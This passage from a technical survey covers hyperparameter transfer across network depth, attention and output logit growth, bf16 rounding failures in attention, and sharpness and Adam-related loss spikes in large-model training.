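Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, extended the spectral condition for width to depth. Let c be the branch multiplier. Let a be the factor by which each of a block's two initial matrices can stretch a vector, in root-mean-square size, and let b be the corresponding factor for their updates. The condition sets each type of change to order 1/L:

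- with one matrix updated, c·a·b = 1/L
- with both matrices updated, c·b² = 1/L

Together these imply b = a. Since μP sets a to about 1, the multiplier c must be 1/L. A block with a single matrix has no second requirement, so it can use any multiplier up to order 1/√L, including 1/√L and 1/L. Blocks with three or more matrices follow the same rule as blocks with two.

This derivation explains why one-matrix and two-matrix blocks can favour different rules. But it does not settle the dispute over α, because it assumes that the joint effect of both updates should be as large as possible, which someone who cares more about feature diversity need not accept. It also uses a linear network and a single training step. In experiments on GPT-2-style language models, Zheng and colleagues found stable feature learning and reliable transfer with the 1/L rule, while SP and the 1/√L rule were often unstable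 or failed to transfer. They also derived learning rates for several other optimisers, including Muon, Shampoo and SOAP.

The argument for Adam relies on each weight moving by a fixed amount, so it does not directly cover Scion, which limits the norm of a whole matrix update. In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) derived the same learning-rate factor, L^(α−1), for Scion by a different route. They call the version with α = 1 Complete Scion. They observed learning-rate transfer across depth in small language models, in vision transformers trained on ImageNet and in perceptron-based image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

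Normalised transformers, or nGPT, need a different form of the rule because they have no ordinary residual addition. Each block moves the stream part of the way towards the branch's output and then rescales the result to length 1. The size of this move starts at 0.05 in the original design. The νGPT rules of Shigida and colleagues divide this starting value by the factor by which depth has increased, so a model four times as deep as the base model starts at 0.0125. The learning rate does not change with depth. Shigida and colleagues report transfer across depth and stable training of deep models with these rules.

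### Infinite-depth limits

When a network has very many blocks, one can treat the layer number as a continuous time that runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. At α = 1/2, each block adds a small random step, and the features follow a stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with continual random changes. At α = 1, these random changes vanish in the limit, and the features follow an ordinary differential equation.

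Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) proved in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that training converges to such a stochastic limit at α = 1/2 for blocks with one matrix, under certain technical conditions. The main difficulty is that backpropagation reuses the forward weights, which can correlate gradients with features. This reuse is harmless in wide networks at initialisation, but after training steps the correlation persists even at infinite width.

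Increasing depth removes the effect of reusing the forward pass's weights in the backward pass. In a network of L blocks, the reused weights contribute about 1/L² per block, compared with 1/L for the main effect of training. With 64 blocks, the totals are about 1/64 and 1. Yao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128. When they started the backward pass from a separate random copy of the weights, the loss curves closely matched those of normal training, even at moderate depth.

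Yao and colleagues used blocks that compute Wφ(h), the form for which Yang and colleagues found no benefit beyond 8 layers, but they report that training and test performance both improved with depth. Yao and colleagues used SGD and Yang and colleagues used Adam, which might explain the difference, but neither group tested this.

At the other end of the range, *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) shows that depth can substitute for width inside the blocks. Suppose a network has a stream of fixed width, L blocks with M hidden units each, and a branch multiplier proportional to 1/(LM). After a fixed number of training steps, its output differs from the infinite-depth limit by at most on the order of 1/L + 1/√(LM). With 100 blocks of 400 hidden units, these terms are 0.01 and 0.005. The limit is the same for any M, so a very deep network behaves as if its blocks were infinitely wide. If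 the multiplier exceeds 1/(LM) by a factor that grows without bound, the limit becomes lazy, which agrees with the argument for α = 1.

But the α = 1 limit has a weakness too. In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) calculated what such a network learns in its first three steps of gradient descent. They took width and depth to infinity first, then the number of training examples, and finally the number of input dimensions. To the order they calculated, the output after one or two steps was the same as if the neural tangent kernel had stayed fixed, and a difference appeared only at the third step.

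Even then, the network could learn only a linear function of its inputs when they had many dimensions. Its output depends on powers of the normalised dot product x·x′/d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For two independent inputs, this product is about 1/√d. At d = 10,000 it is about 0.01 and its square is about 0.0001, so the nonlinear terms almost vanish. In numerical tests, the learned function also became closer to linear as d grew. Narovlansky and Hanin conclude that these limits are "surprisingly rigid" and may be inadequate models of feature learning.

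The result covers only early training with squared loss, though Narovlansky and Hanin conjecture that the same pattern holds at later steps. The blocks also have a single matrix each, so they lack the interaction between matrices that motivates α = 1 in transformers. The result therefore does not show that CompleteP fails in practice.

### Conflicting results on transfer

Yang and colleagues found transfer at α = 1/2 but not at α = 1, while Dey and colleagues found the reverse. The number of matrices per block can explain the disagreement, because Yang's result is for blocks with one matrix and Dey's is for transformers, whose blocks have several.

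Results for transformers also conflict. According to Shigida and colleagues, *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found transfer at both values of α. Pot and colleagues' analysis for Scion also predicts transfer at both. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate of a norm-based optimiser stayed near 1/4 under three ways of scaling the residual connections. Shigida and colleagues consider transfer at α = 1 uncontested and transfer at smaller values unsettled, yet they cite work on a different normalised transformer, trained mostly with Muon, that found Depth-μP necessary.

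Some of these differences may come from the length of training. Dey and colleagues found that the loss becomes less sensitive to the learning rate when models train on more tokens, so a shift in the best rate would be harder to detect.

Few tests have used large models. Yang and colleagues' experiments that favour α = 1/2 used perceptrons of width 256, and Dey and colleagues compared the two values of α on models of up to 1.9 billion parameters. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer* trained a model with 7.2 billion parameters on 143 billion tokens, using an extended form of CompleteP. But its benchmark comparison at that size tested one set of hyperparameters for the whole model against separate sets for its parts, so it provides no evidence about α.

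Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, propose a steeper rule for convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, in which the learning rate falls with depth L as L^(−3/2). Quadrupling the depth would then reduce the learning rate by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of two for Depth-μP with Adam and no change for CompleteP.

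Part of the disagreement arises because Wu and colleagues put the factor 1/√L in the initial weights of the residual branches rather than in a separate multiplier, so it does not shrink later updates. For SGD and one-matrix blocks, this difference alone would require the learning rate to fall as 1/L. The remaining factor of 1/√L probably comes from their criterion, which limits the average size of the first update across the whole network. They chose the best learning rates from sweeps early in training, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the best rate's dependence on depth can change between the middle and the end of a run.

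## Growing logits and rounding error

Rules for initial weights and learning rates mainly control the first updates of a run. Over thousands of steps the weights grow, and the logits entering the softmax can grow with them, both in attention and at the output head. Large logits saturate the softmax, and 16-bit arithmetic is too coarse at that size to represent the differences between them.

### Why attention logits grow

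The score between tokens i and j is (W_q xᵢ)·(W_k xⱼ)/√d, where W_q and W_k are the query and key matrices, xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' normalised vectors, and d is the head size. Normalisation fixes the size of the vectors but not of the matrices, so if training doubles both matrices, the scores quadruple.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* that attention logits were the only quantity they tested that depends on the square of the weights' size, so these logits become large first. The learning rate mainly determined how much the weights grew. The logits grew because queries and keys became longer, not because they became better aligned. μP's attention divisor is meant to offset the growth caused by better alignment.

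A head with a saturated softmax learns little about where to attend, because the derivatives are close to zero, but its attention can still shift abruptly. Lengthening a key by 1 per cent raises a score of 10 by 0.1, which shifts the attention weight by at most about 0.025. It raises a score of 10,000 by 100, which is enough to move all the attention from one token to another.

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured this concentration by the entropy of the attention weights, which is ln T when T tokens share the attention equally and 0 when one token gets all of it. They proved a lower limit on the entropy that depends on σ, the product of the spectral norms of the combined query-key matrix and the matrix of dot products between the inputs. For large σ the limit is about Tσe^(−σ). With 1,024 tokens,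 the highest possible entropy is 6.93, and the lower limit is 6.4 at σ = 5, 0.49 at σ = 10 and 0.00004 at σ = 20. Some inputs reach the limit, but a large σ does not always cause collapse.

To test whether low attention entropy causes instability, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all attention logits of a vision transformer by ten partway through training. Doing this at epoch 10, during warmup, reduced the entropy of the first block to near zero and made training unstable. At epoch 50, the entropy fell less and the model recovered, but its final accuracy was lower. In the unstable run, the sharpness of the loss also rose above the level at which gradient steps overshoot, so low entropy may cause instability by increasing sharpness.

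Giorlandino and Goldt found the same saturated state in networks whose query and key weights start out large, whereas here it develops during training. Hong and Lee, in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers*, blame the softmax, whose output depends strongly on the variance of its inputs. But the softmax cannot be the whole cause, because Wortsman and colleagues still saw unstable logit growth after replacing it with a function applied to each score separately.

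### QK-normalisation, σReparam and QK-clip

QK-normalisation applies LayerNorm or RMSNorm to every query and key before their dot product. Both vectors then have length √d, so no score can exceed √d·√d/√d = √d, which is 11.3 for heads of size 128. Doubling W_q no longer changes the scores, but the learned scales in the normalisation can still raise this limit.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a model with 8 billion parameters whose loss fell normally at first, then began rising steadily within 2,000 steps. Attention logits had grown past 50,000, and each token attended to only one other. The developers therefore adopted QK-normalisation, and models then trained stably at the same learning rate of 0.001.

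σReparam, the remedy of Zhai and colleagues, acts on the weights instead. It replaces each matrix W with

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) W

where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The spectral norm of Ŵ is therefore |γ|. An ordinary Adam step can change the spectral norm more in a wider matrix. With σReparam the norm changes only through γ, at a rate that does not depend on width. This slows the growth of the logits without capping them.

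A vision transformer trained on ImageNet diverged with seven of eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With σReparam, all eight trained, to an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent, even though Zhai and colleagues had removed the pre-norm layers. The learned γ matters, since accuracy in a comparable test was 82.2 per cent with σReparam but only 69.8 per cent with every spectral norm fixed at 1.

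QK-clip intervenes only when a logit is already too large. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI developed it for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion active per token, and describes it in *Kimi K2* (2025). After each optimiser step, the algorithm takes each head's largest logit S in the batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it computes γ = τ/S and multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √γ each. With τ = 100 and S = 400, both matrices shrink by half and the largest logit falls back to 100. All heads share the part of the keys that carries rotary position embeddings, so the algorithm leaves that part alone and multiplies the matching part of the queries by γ.

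The team could not use QK-normalisation because its attention method stores compressed keys and never fully reconstructs them when the model generates text. It also rejected soft-capping, which limits the scores just before the softmax, because the dot products themselves can still grow.

Muon, the team's optimiser, seems to make the problem worse. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, logits soon passed 1,000. Muon gives all of an update's singular values the same size, whereas a few large ones dominate a typical Adam update. The team hypothesises that Muon's updates are therefore more likely to line up with directions in which the weights are already large. The team found that Muon spreads the singular values of trained weights more evenly than Adam does, which fits the hypothesis but does not test whether the updates line up with those directions.

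During the training of Kimi K2, 12.7 per cent of attention heads triggered the clip at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. The run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In a model with 3 billion parameters, clipping at a threshold as low as 30 had a negligible effect on the loss.

Large logits do not always mean failure. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found attention logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a released model. They came from attention-sink heads whose queries and keys contain large learned constants. The maximum logit stayed within 1 per cent of its original value during fine-tuning.

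| Model | Parameters | Attention logits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 8B | Above 50,000 | Unstable loss and gradients |
| Language models of Wortsman and colleagues | Up to 4.8B | Above 10,000 | All diverged |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B | About 4,800 | No further growth in fine-tuning |
| Kimi Team's test model | 53B (9B active) | Above 1,000 | A level that usually brought instability |
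| Kimi K2 with QK-clip | 1.04T (32B active) | Capped at 100 | No loss spikes |

No single threshold fits all these models, so a developer probably learns more from whether the largest logit is still growing than from its size.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

Wortsman and colleagues showed that researchers can study these failures cheaply, because a high learning rate makes small models fail in the same way as large ones. They trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and summarised the results as learning-rate sensitivity:

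sensitivity = average over learning rates of [min(final loss, initial loss) − best final loss]

The minimum stops one diverged run from dominating the average. With their vocabulary of 32,101 tokens, the initial loss is about 10.4. If five of the seven learning rates reach a loss of 3.0 and the other two diverge, the sensitivity is 2 × 7.4/7, or about 2.1. A model that fails to learn at every learning rate would score zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the losses.

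Without QK-normalisation, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained even at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size, and it rose faster with added layers than with added width. Longer warmup and independent weight decay both reduced this sensitivity.

μP solved only part of the problem. It kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes, but it neither lowered the loss nor reduced sensitivity, and models still needed QK-normalisation at high learning rates. The main test changed only the learning rates of the linear layers. Adding μP's smaller output weights and its attention divisor, along with query weights that start at zero, brought no measurable improvement at the largest size. This is unsurprising, since μP controls how the effect of a step depends on width, not how far the weights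 grow over many steps. Wortsman and colleagues point out that high sensitivity matters less in practice if the best rate does not move.

They also predicted a training failure. For each learning rate, they plotted the largest attention logit at step 2,000 against model size and fitted a quadratic curve. Every run with a logit above 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 put the next model, with 4.8 billion parameters, above that level. When they trained this model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. One confirmed prediction is limited evidence, but the method needs only short runs of smaller models.

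Weight growth also had the less visible effect of shrinking gradients. Larger weights enlarge the residual stream, and the final normalisation divides the gradient by the stream's size. In the largest models at the highest learning rates, gradients shrank to about 10⁻⁸, the usual value of Adam's ε, so the updates became too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model.

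### Drift in the output logits

The output head computes the logits z = Eh, where h is a token's final vector and E has one row for each vocabulary entry. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. The pᵢ and the yᵢ each sum to 1, so the row gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row of E unchanged.

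Adam breaks this balance by dividing each entry's gradient by its typical size. Suppose three tokens have steady gradients of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in one column of E. These sum to zero, but Adam turns them into steps of +η, −η and −η, so the column's average falls by η/3 at every step. In real vocabularies, gradient sizes differ greatly between common and rare tokens, and the average row can drift in one direction for a long time.

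In exact arithmetic, this drift would affect training only through weight decay. It adds the same number to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. It also leaves the gradient that flows back to h unchanged, because the average row enters that gradient multiplied by the sum of the (pᵢ − yᵢ), which is zero.

The drift matters in bf16 because the gap between neighbouring representable numbers grows with their size. The gap is 0.0625 between 8 and 16, and 4 between 512 and 1,024. Logits of 12 and 11 give the first token 2.7 times the probability of the second. If drift lowers both by 600, they become −588 and −589, and bf16 rounds both to −588, so the model gives the two tokens equal probability.

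### Late divergence and its remedies

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues connected this loss of precision to the late, unrecoverable failures of their 404-million-parameter models. All their models used QK-normalisation, which ruled out growing attention logits as the cause. They measured rounding error by recomputing the output logits in fp32 from the same final vectors and comparing them with the bf16 logits.

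In the precision tests, which trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The stable runs with an fp32 head also developed large logits, so logit growth alone was not enough to make training fail. Since the runs differed only in the precision of the head, this is good evidence that rounding was a cause of the failures rather than just a symptom.

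There are three cheaper remedies than an fp32 head, which slows one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model:

- z-loss, which PaLM's developers introduced, adds a penalty of 10⁻⁴ × (ln Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The softmax does not determine the logits' common offset, and the penalty holds it near the point where Z = 1.
- μ-centering subtracts the average row from E after every step.
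- SGD with momentum replaces AdamW on the output head only. It does not rescale entries individually, so the updates keep their zero sum.

In the 28-million-parameter models, each of these prevented the failure across five random seeds and kept the rounding error bounded. Their results differed more in the 404-million-parameter models. At the highest learning rate, 0.3, every version with AdamW on the head failed, including those with z-loss or μ-centering, while SGD with momentum stayed stable. Wortsman and colleagues earlier found that z-loss prevented output logits from diverging at every size they tested, and that weight decay also helped in larger models.

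These learning rates are far above normal. The precision tests used a peak rate of 0.1, 125 times that of the smallest K2-Horizon model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that spikes in ordinary large runs may behave differently.

Brief, recoverable spikes were common in their experiments when RMSNorm had no learned scales. Adding the scales greatly reduced the spikes in five matched pairs of runs but did not prevent the late divergence.

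### Biased rounding inside attention

Rounding can also corrupt the gradients of attention. Most developers compute attention with flash attention, an algorithm that processes the scores in blocks and never stores the full matrix. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) investigates a failure that users had reported for over two years, in which the loss of a small GPT-2 model explodes after several thousand steps of bf16 training with flash attention.

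They replayed the same batches in the same order and changed one part of the computation at a time. Using flash attention in only the second layer was enough to cause the failure. Computing only the product of the attention weights and the values in fp32 prevented it.

The algorithm subtracts each row's largest score before taking exponentials, so the largest weight is exactly 1 before normalisation. When several tokens tie for the maximum and their values in some feature are mostly negative, the weighted sum of those values tends to round in the same direction. In one case, bf16 stored −4.704 as −4.719. The backward pass reuses the rounded output, and the error adds a small multiple of a low-rank matrix to the gradient of the query weights. That matrix was nearly the same across tokens and steps, and the multiples mostly had the same sign, so the errors accumulated instead of cancelling.

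Qiu and Yao's fix subtracts a larger number when there is a tie, so that every weight is below 1. This does not change the result in exact arithmetic. With this fix, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without the explosion.

The fix doesn't work for every model. Junlin Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the algorithm. After 25 billion tokens of stable training, the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. When they used Qiu and Yao's released code on this model, training stalled early because the code's larger shift made the exponentials underflow. If the largest score is 1,000 and the algorithm subtracts 2,000, the largest exponential is exp(−1,000), which rounds to zero even in fp32.

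The excess gradient came from two of the 24 layers. Recomputing only their backward pass in fp32, with every activation unchanged, cut the gradient norm more than a hundredfold. Part of the error came from rounding a step in the forward softmax. The rest arose because, as in the output head, gradients that should sum to zero did not. The gradients for the scores in a row should sum to zero because adding a constant to all those scores does not change the softmax output. When they do, any vector shared by all the keys cancels out of the query gradient, which is the sum of each score's gradient times its key.

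Rounding the score gradients to bf16 leaves a small nonzero sum, which multiplies the average key. In the paper's example, the four score gradients are 1 + 3/1,024, −1, −3/1,024 and 0, and the first entry of every key is 65,536. bf16 rounds the first gradient to 1. With a scale factor of 1/8, the first entry of the query gradient becomes −24 instead of 0.

Junlin Chen and colleagues compared several ways of computing attention in otherwise identical runs. Their method, GProj, subtracts a small multiple of the attention weights from the rounded gradients so that they sum to zero again.

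| Attention computation | Typical score in the two layers after 33.6B tokens | Final loss compared with fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 12,843 and 51,057 | 0.2 higher |
| Forward softmax repaired | 39,205 and 49,158 | 0.01–0.02 higher |
| GProj | 8 and 7 | Same |
| fp32 attention | 7 and 7 | – |

The second and third rows differ only in the backward pass, so in this model rounding error caused the logits to grow. Larger keys then amplify the error. The run with the repaired softmax looked stable to the end, even though its query gradients in these layers were badly wrong. GProj added 4.7 per cent to the time per step, while the faster fp32 version added 33 per cent. The tests cover one model size and one head size.

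### Monitors for specific faults

With fused attention code, reading the largest logit during a run takes a lot of extra computation, and loss and gradient norm can look normal long after a fault has begun. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, propose finding where a known fault first has a lasting effect and monitoring that. The biased rounding errors that Qiu and Yao describe accumulate in a few directions, so recent changes to the query and key weights should become concentrated in those directions.

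Huang and colleagues tested this by reducing the numerical precision of the inputs to the attention backward pass in a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters. In the most severe version, the loss began to rise at about step 19,000. At step 15,000 the loss and gradient norm were still falling, but the stable rank of the weight changes over the last 500 steps was 51 per cent of that in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights themselves was 96 per cent of its healthy value, because 500 steps change the weights only slightly.

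For milder faults, monitoring the product W_qW_kᵀ, which determines the scores, gave a clearer signal than monitoring the two matrices separately. In one run, the loss began to rise at step 36,000. The effective rank of the recent change in the product was 26 per cent below its healthy value 1,000 steps before that, compared with 17 per cent for the separate matrices.

A second monitor tracks the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, which falls when the router comes to favour a single expert. At step 15,000 of the severe attention fault, this entropy differed from that of the healthy run by less than 0.6 per cent, so the two monitors together can indicate which module is failing. However, the faults were artificial, and the warning relied on comparison with an otherwise identical healthy run, which a developer training one large model does not have.

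## Sharpness, Adam and the onset of loss spikes

A run with accurate arithmetic and moderate logits can still spike if its steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. The usual measure of curvature is sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Sharpness changes greatly during training, so a learning rate that is safe at initialisation may not stay safe.

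### The 2/λ limit on a quadratic

The loss ½λx² has curvature λ. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so the magnitude of x shrinks if ηλ is below 2 and grows without limit if it is above 2.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses a curvature of 20 as an example, which puts the limit on the learning rate η at 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8, and about 1 per cent of the error remains after 20 steps. At 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the error grows 38-fold over the same number of steps.

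With more than one direction, the loss can keep falling for some time above the limit. For example, we can add a second direction y with curvature 1 and start from x = 0.001 and y = 1 with η = 0.11. At first y accounts for nearly all of the loss, and y shrinks by 11 per cent per step, so the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.014 over 17 steps. By then x is large enough that its growth outweighs the shrinking of y, so the loss rises at step 18 and reaches about 22 by step 40.

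### Sharpness and the tangent kernel

For half the sum of squared errors, the Hessian has two parts:

H = Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ)

Let K be the matrix whose rows are the gradients ∇f(xᵢ). The first part is KᵀK, while the neural tangent kernel is KKᵀ. The two have the same nonzero eigenvalues, because KKᵀu = λu implies KᵀK(Kᵀu) = λ(Kᵀu). The second part is proportional to the errors, so it shrinks as the network fits its data. Near a good fit, the sharpness is therefore close to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, and the step-size limit 2/λ is the same as in kernel training.

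A lazy network has a fixed kernel, so its sharpness hardly changes. In a network that learns features, the kernel changes and the largest stable learning rate changes with it. In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) found that the first part of the Hessian drives the early rise in sharpness under μP.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

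Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and found that the sharpness almost always kept rising while it was below 2/η. They call this progressive sharpening. In a VGG image classifier trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The largest stable learning rate therefore fell from 0.32 to 0.0009, so an estimate based on the initial weights would have overestimated the final value by a factor of about 350.

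At practical learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/η long before training ends. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200. The weights then oscillated along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge, because the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η and the loss kept falling, though unevenly. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

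Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training survives. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, write the model as two equations, where x is the displacement along the steepest direction and λ is the sharpness:

x ← (1 − ηλ)x

λ ← λ + η(a − bx²)

Here a is the natural rate of sharpening and b is positive. While x is small, λ rises. Once λ passes 2/η, x grows until bx² exceeds a, and λ then falls back below 2/η. Then x shrinks and the cycle starts again. The model assumes progressive sharpening, and *Self-Stabilization* does not explain why sharpening occurs.

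Most developers train on random batches instead, and the sharpness then does not settle at a fixed value, although large steps and small batches keep it lower. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the second derivative of the loss shrinks as predictions become confident. For two classes this derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

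### Adam's stability limit

Adam divides each weight's step by √v + ε, where v is the running average of its squared gradient. The relevant curvature is therefore that of the preconditioned Hessian, in which each row of H is divided by the same number. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) found that its largest eigenvalue, the preconditioned sharpness, typically rises to

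(2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

and stays there. For β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. The extra factor of 19 comes from averaging the gradients. If a gradient changes sign at every step, most of it cancels in the running average m, which keeps only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), or 1/19, of its size.

This threshold is exact only if v is fixed. With v frozen at a value from the middle of a run, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising at the edge of stability. With normal Adam, v adapted and the ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, while the preconditioned sharpness stayed near 38/η. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that v's ability to adapt and the higher threshold may explain why Adam is so forgiving.

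### Spikes from a decaying second moment

Adam can also cause a spike when the curvature is constant. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the loss ½θ², where gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. Adam's loss fell steadily and then spiked, even at a learning rate of 0.001. As θ approached the minimum, the gradient and v shrank, so the effective learning rate η/√v grew. The spike began when this rate reached about 38.

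In a run with β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at step 782 and the gradient began to grow, but the gradient was still so small that v kept falling by 1 per cent per step. The loss started to recover only at step 845, after the gradient had become large enough to raise v. If v had kept falling at 1 per cent per step for all 63 steps, √v would have fallen by 27 per cent, making the effective learning rate about 37 per cent too high. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v responded quickly and the loss only oscillated.

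Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls normally.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, v decays, and the preconditioned sharpness rises.
3. The preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, the gradient turns towards the steepest direction, and the loss jumps while v is still falling.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v.
5. The preconditioned sharpness falls below the limit and the loss recovers.

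They proved that this sequence occurs for ½θ² without momentum. They also proved that if β₂ is close enough to 1, training cannot stay stable throughout when the learning rate decays as a power of the step number with an exponent between −1 and 0.

Ziming Liu (2026), in *Optimization 4*, found that curvature matters as well. He trained a two-parameter network to learn x² with Adam, and the loss spiked about every 250 steps. Between spikes, v decayed by 0.1 per cent per step, or 22 per cent overall, while the curvature slowly rose. Raising β₂ made the spikes less frequent, whereas Bai and colleagues reduced spikes by lowering it. Both results are plausible, because a slower decay of v lengthens the interval between spikes, but if v responds fast enough, a small instability never becomes a spike.

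### Curvature along the gradient

Crossing the limit does not immediately raise the loss, so Bai and colleagues looked for a better predictor. For a step of gradient descent with gradient g, the loss changes by about

−η|g|² + ½η² gᵀHg

This is positive when gᵀHg/|g|², the curvature along the gradient, exceeds 2/η. In the example with two directions, the sharpness is 20 throughout, but the curvature along the gradient starts near 1. At step 17 this curvature reaches 18.3, just above the limit of 18.2, and the next step is the first to raise the loss.

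For Adam, Bai and colleagues put the preconditioned Hessian into the same formula by analogy. In a small network trained with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit ten times, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient was also above the limit. In another network, the preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit at epoch 179, but the loss spiked at epoch 184, when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too.

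The predictor worked less well on a transformer with 10 million parameters, because random batches made the curvature noisy. Brief crossings of the limit often caused no spike. Bai and colleagues therefore required the curvature to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps, and this rule matched all seven spikes in the run. The rule is better at identifying spikes than forecasting them, because they chose it after examining the same run and it uses the curvature one step ahead.

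Bai and colleagues also trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. It spiked several times with β₂ = 0.999 and less often with lower values. This supports their explanation, but slow decay of v cannot be the whole cause of spikes in large runs, because K2-Horizon still spiked often with β₂ = 0.95, at which v halves in about 14 steps instead of 693. They acknowledge that curvature and v probably act together in large models.

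### Vanishing gradients in the early layers

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, also start from shrinking gradients, but they attribute the instability to Adam's constant ε and correlation between successive steps. Of the models they trained, the one with 546 billion parameters had prominent loss spikes, the one with 65 billion had moderate spikes, and those with 7 and 30 billion had none.

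Before spikes in the largest model, gradient norms in some early layers had fallen below ε = 10⁻⁸, the constant Adam adds to √v in the denominator of its update. Adam's steps there were therefore tiny, and the weights barely changed. The large batches also averaged out most of the noise, so each layer's gradient was nearly the same from one step to the next. As a result, the ratio m/√v, which leaves out ε, clustered near ±0.92.

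A batch with an unusually large gradient can end this state abruptly. Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady at 10⁻¹⁰, so that Adam moves the weight by about 1 per cent of η at each step. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, a single gradient of 10⁻⁷ raises the next step to about 31 per cent of η. If this happens across a whole layer, later layers receive features unlike those they were trained on, and the next gradients are larger still, which starts a chain reaction. In the 546-billion-parameter model, gradients in the early layers surged one step before the loss did. This would explain why skipping a batch can help even if its data are normal.

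The mathematical argument is weaker than these observations. Molybog and colleagues treat the Hessian as the square of a random matrix to show that correlated steps cause divergence. Their four models also differ in depth, width, batch size and learning rate, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

The two explanations suggest opposite changes to ε. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1, which caps the effective learning rate at 10η. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering ε, even to zero, so that early layers never stall. Either change could work if it keeps √v from crossing ε during training, but a very large ε removes most of Adam's adaptation.

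### What a gradient spike leaves behind

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, found that individual gradients in language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters can suddenly grow to as much as 1,000 times their typical size, usually alongside small bumps in the loss. Scaling or normalising the token vectors made these spikes rarer but did not eliminate them.

Here the lasting harm comes from v being too large. In a simulation with gradients averaging 0.1, a single gradient of 10 distorted m for about 50 steps and v for more than 200, during which Adam's steps were too small. Setting such gradients to zero improved the final perplexity of a 60-million-parameter model. The proposed optimiser, SPAM, instead shrinks them and periodically resets both running averages, with a short warmup after each reset. It achieved lower perplexity than Adam at every model size tested. The experiments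 don't establish what starts the gradient spikes, though Huang and colleagues suspect a link to the edge of stability.

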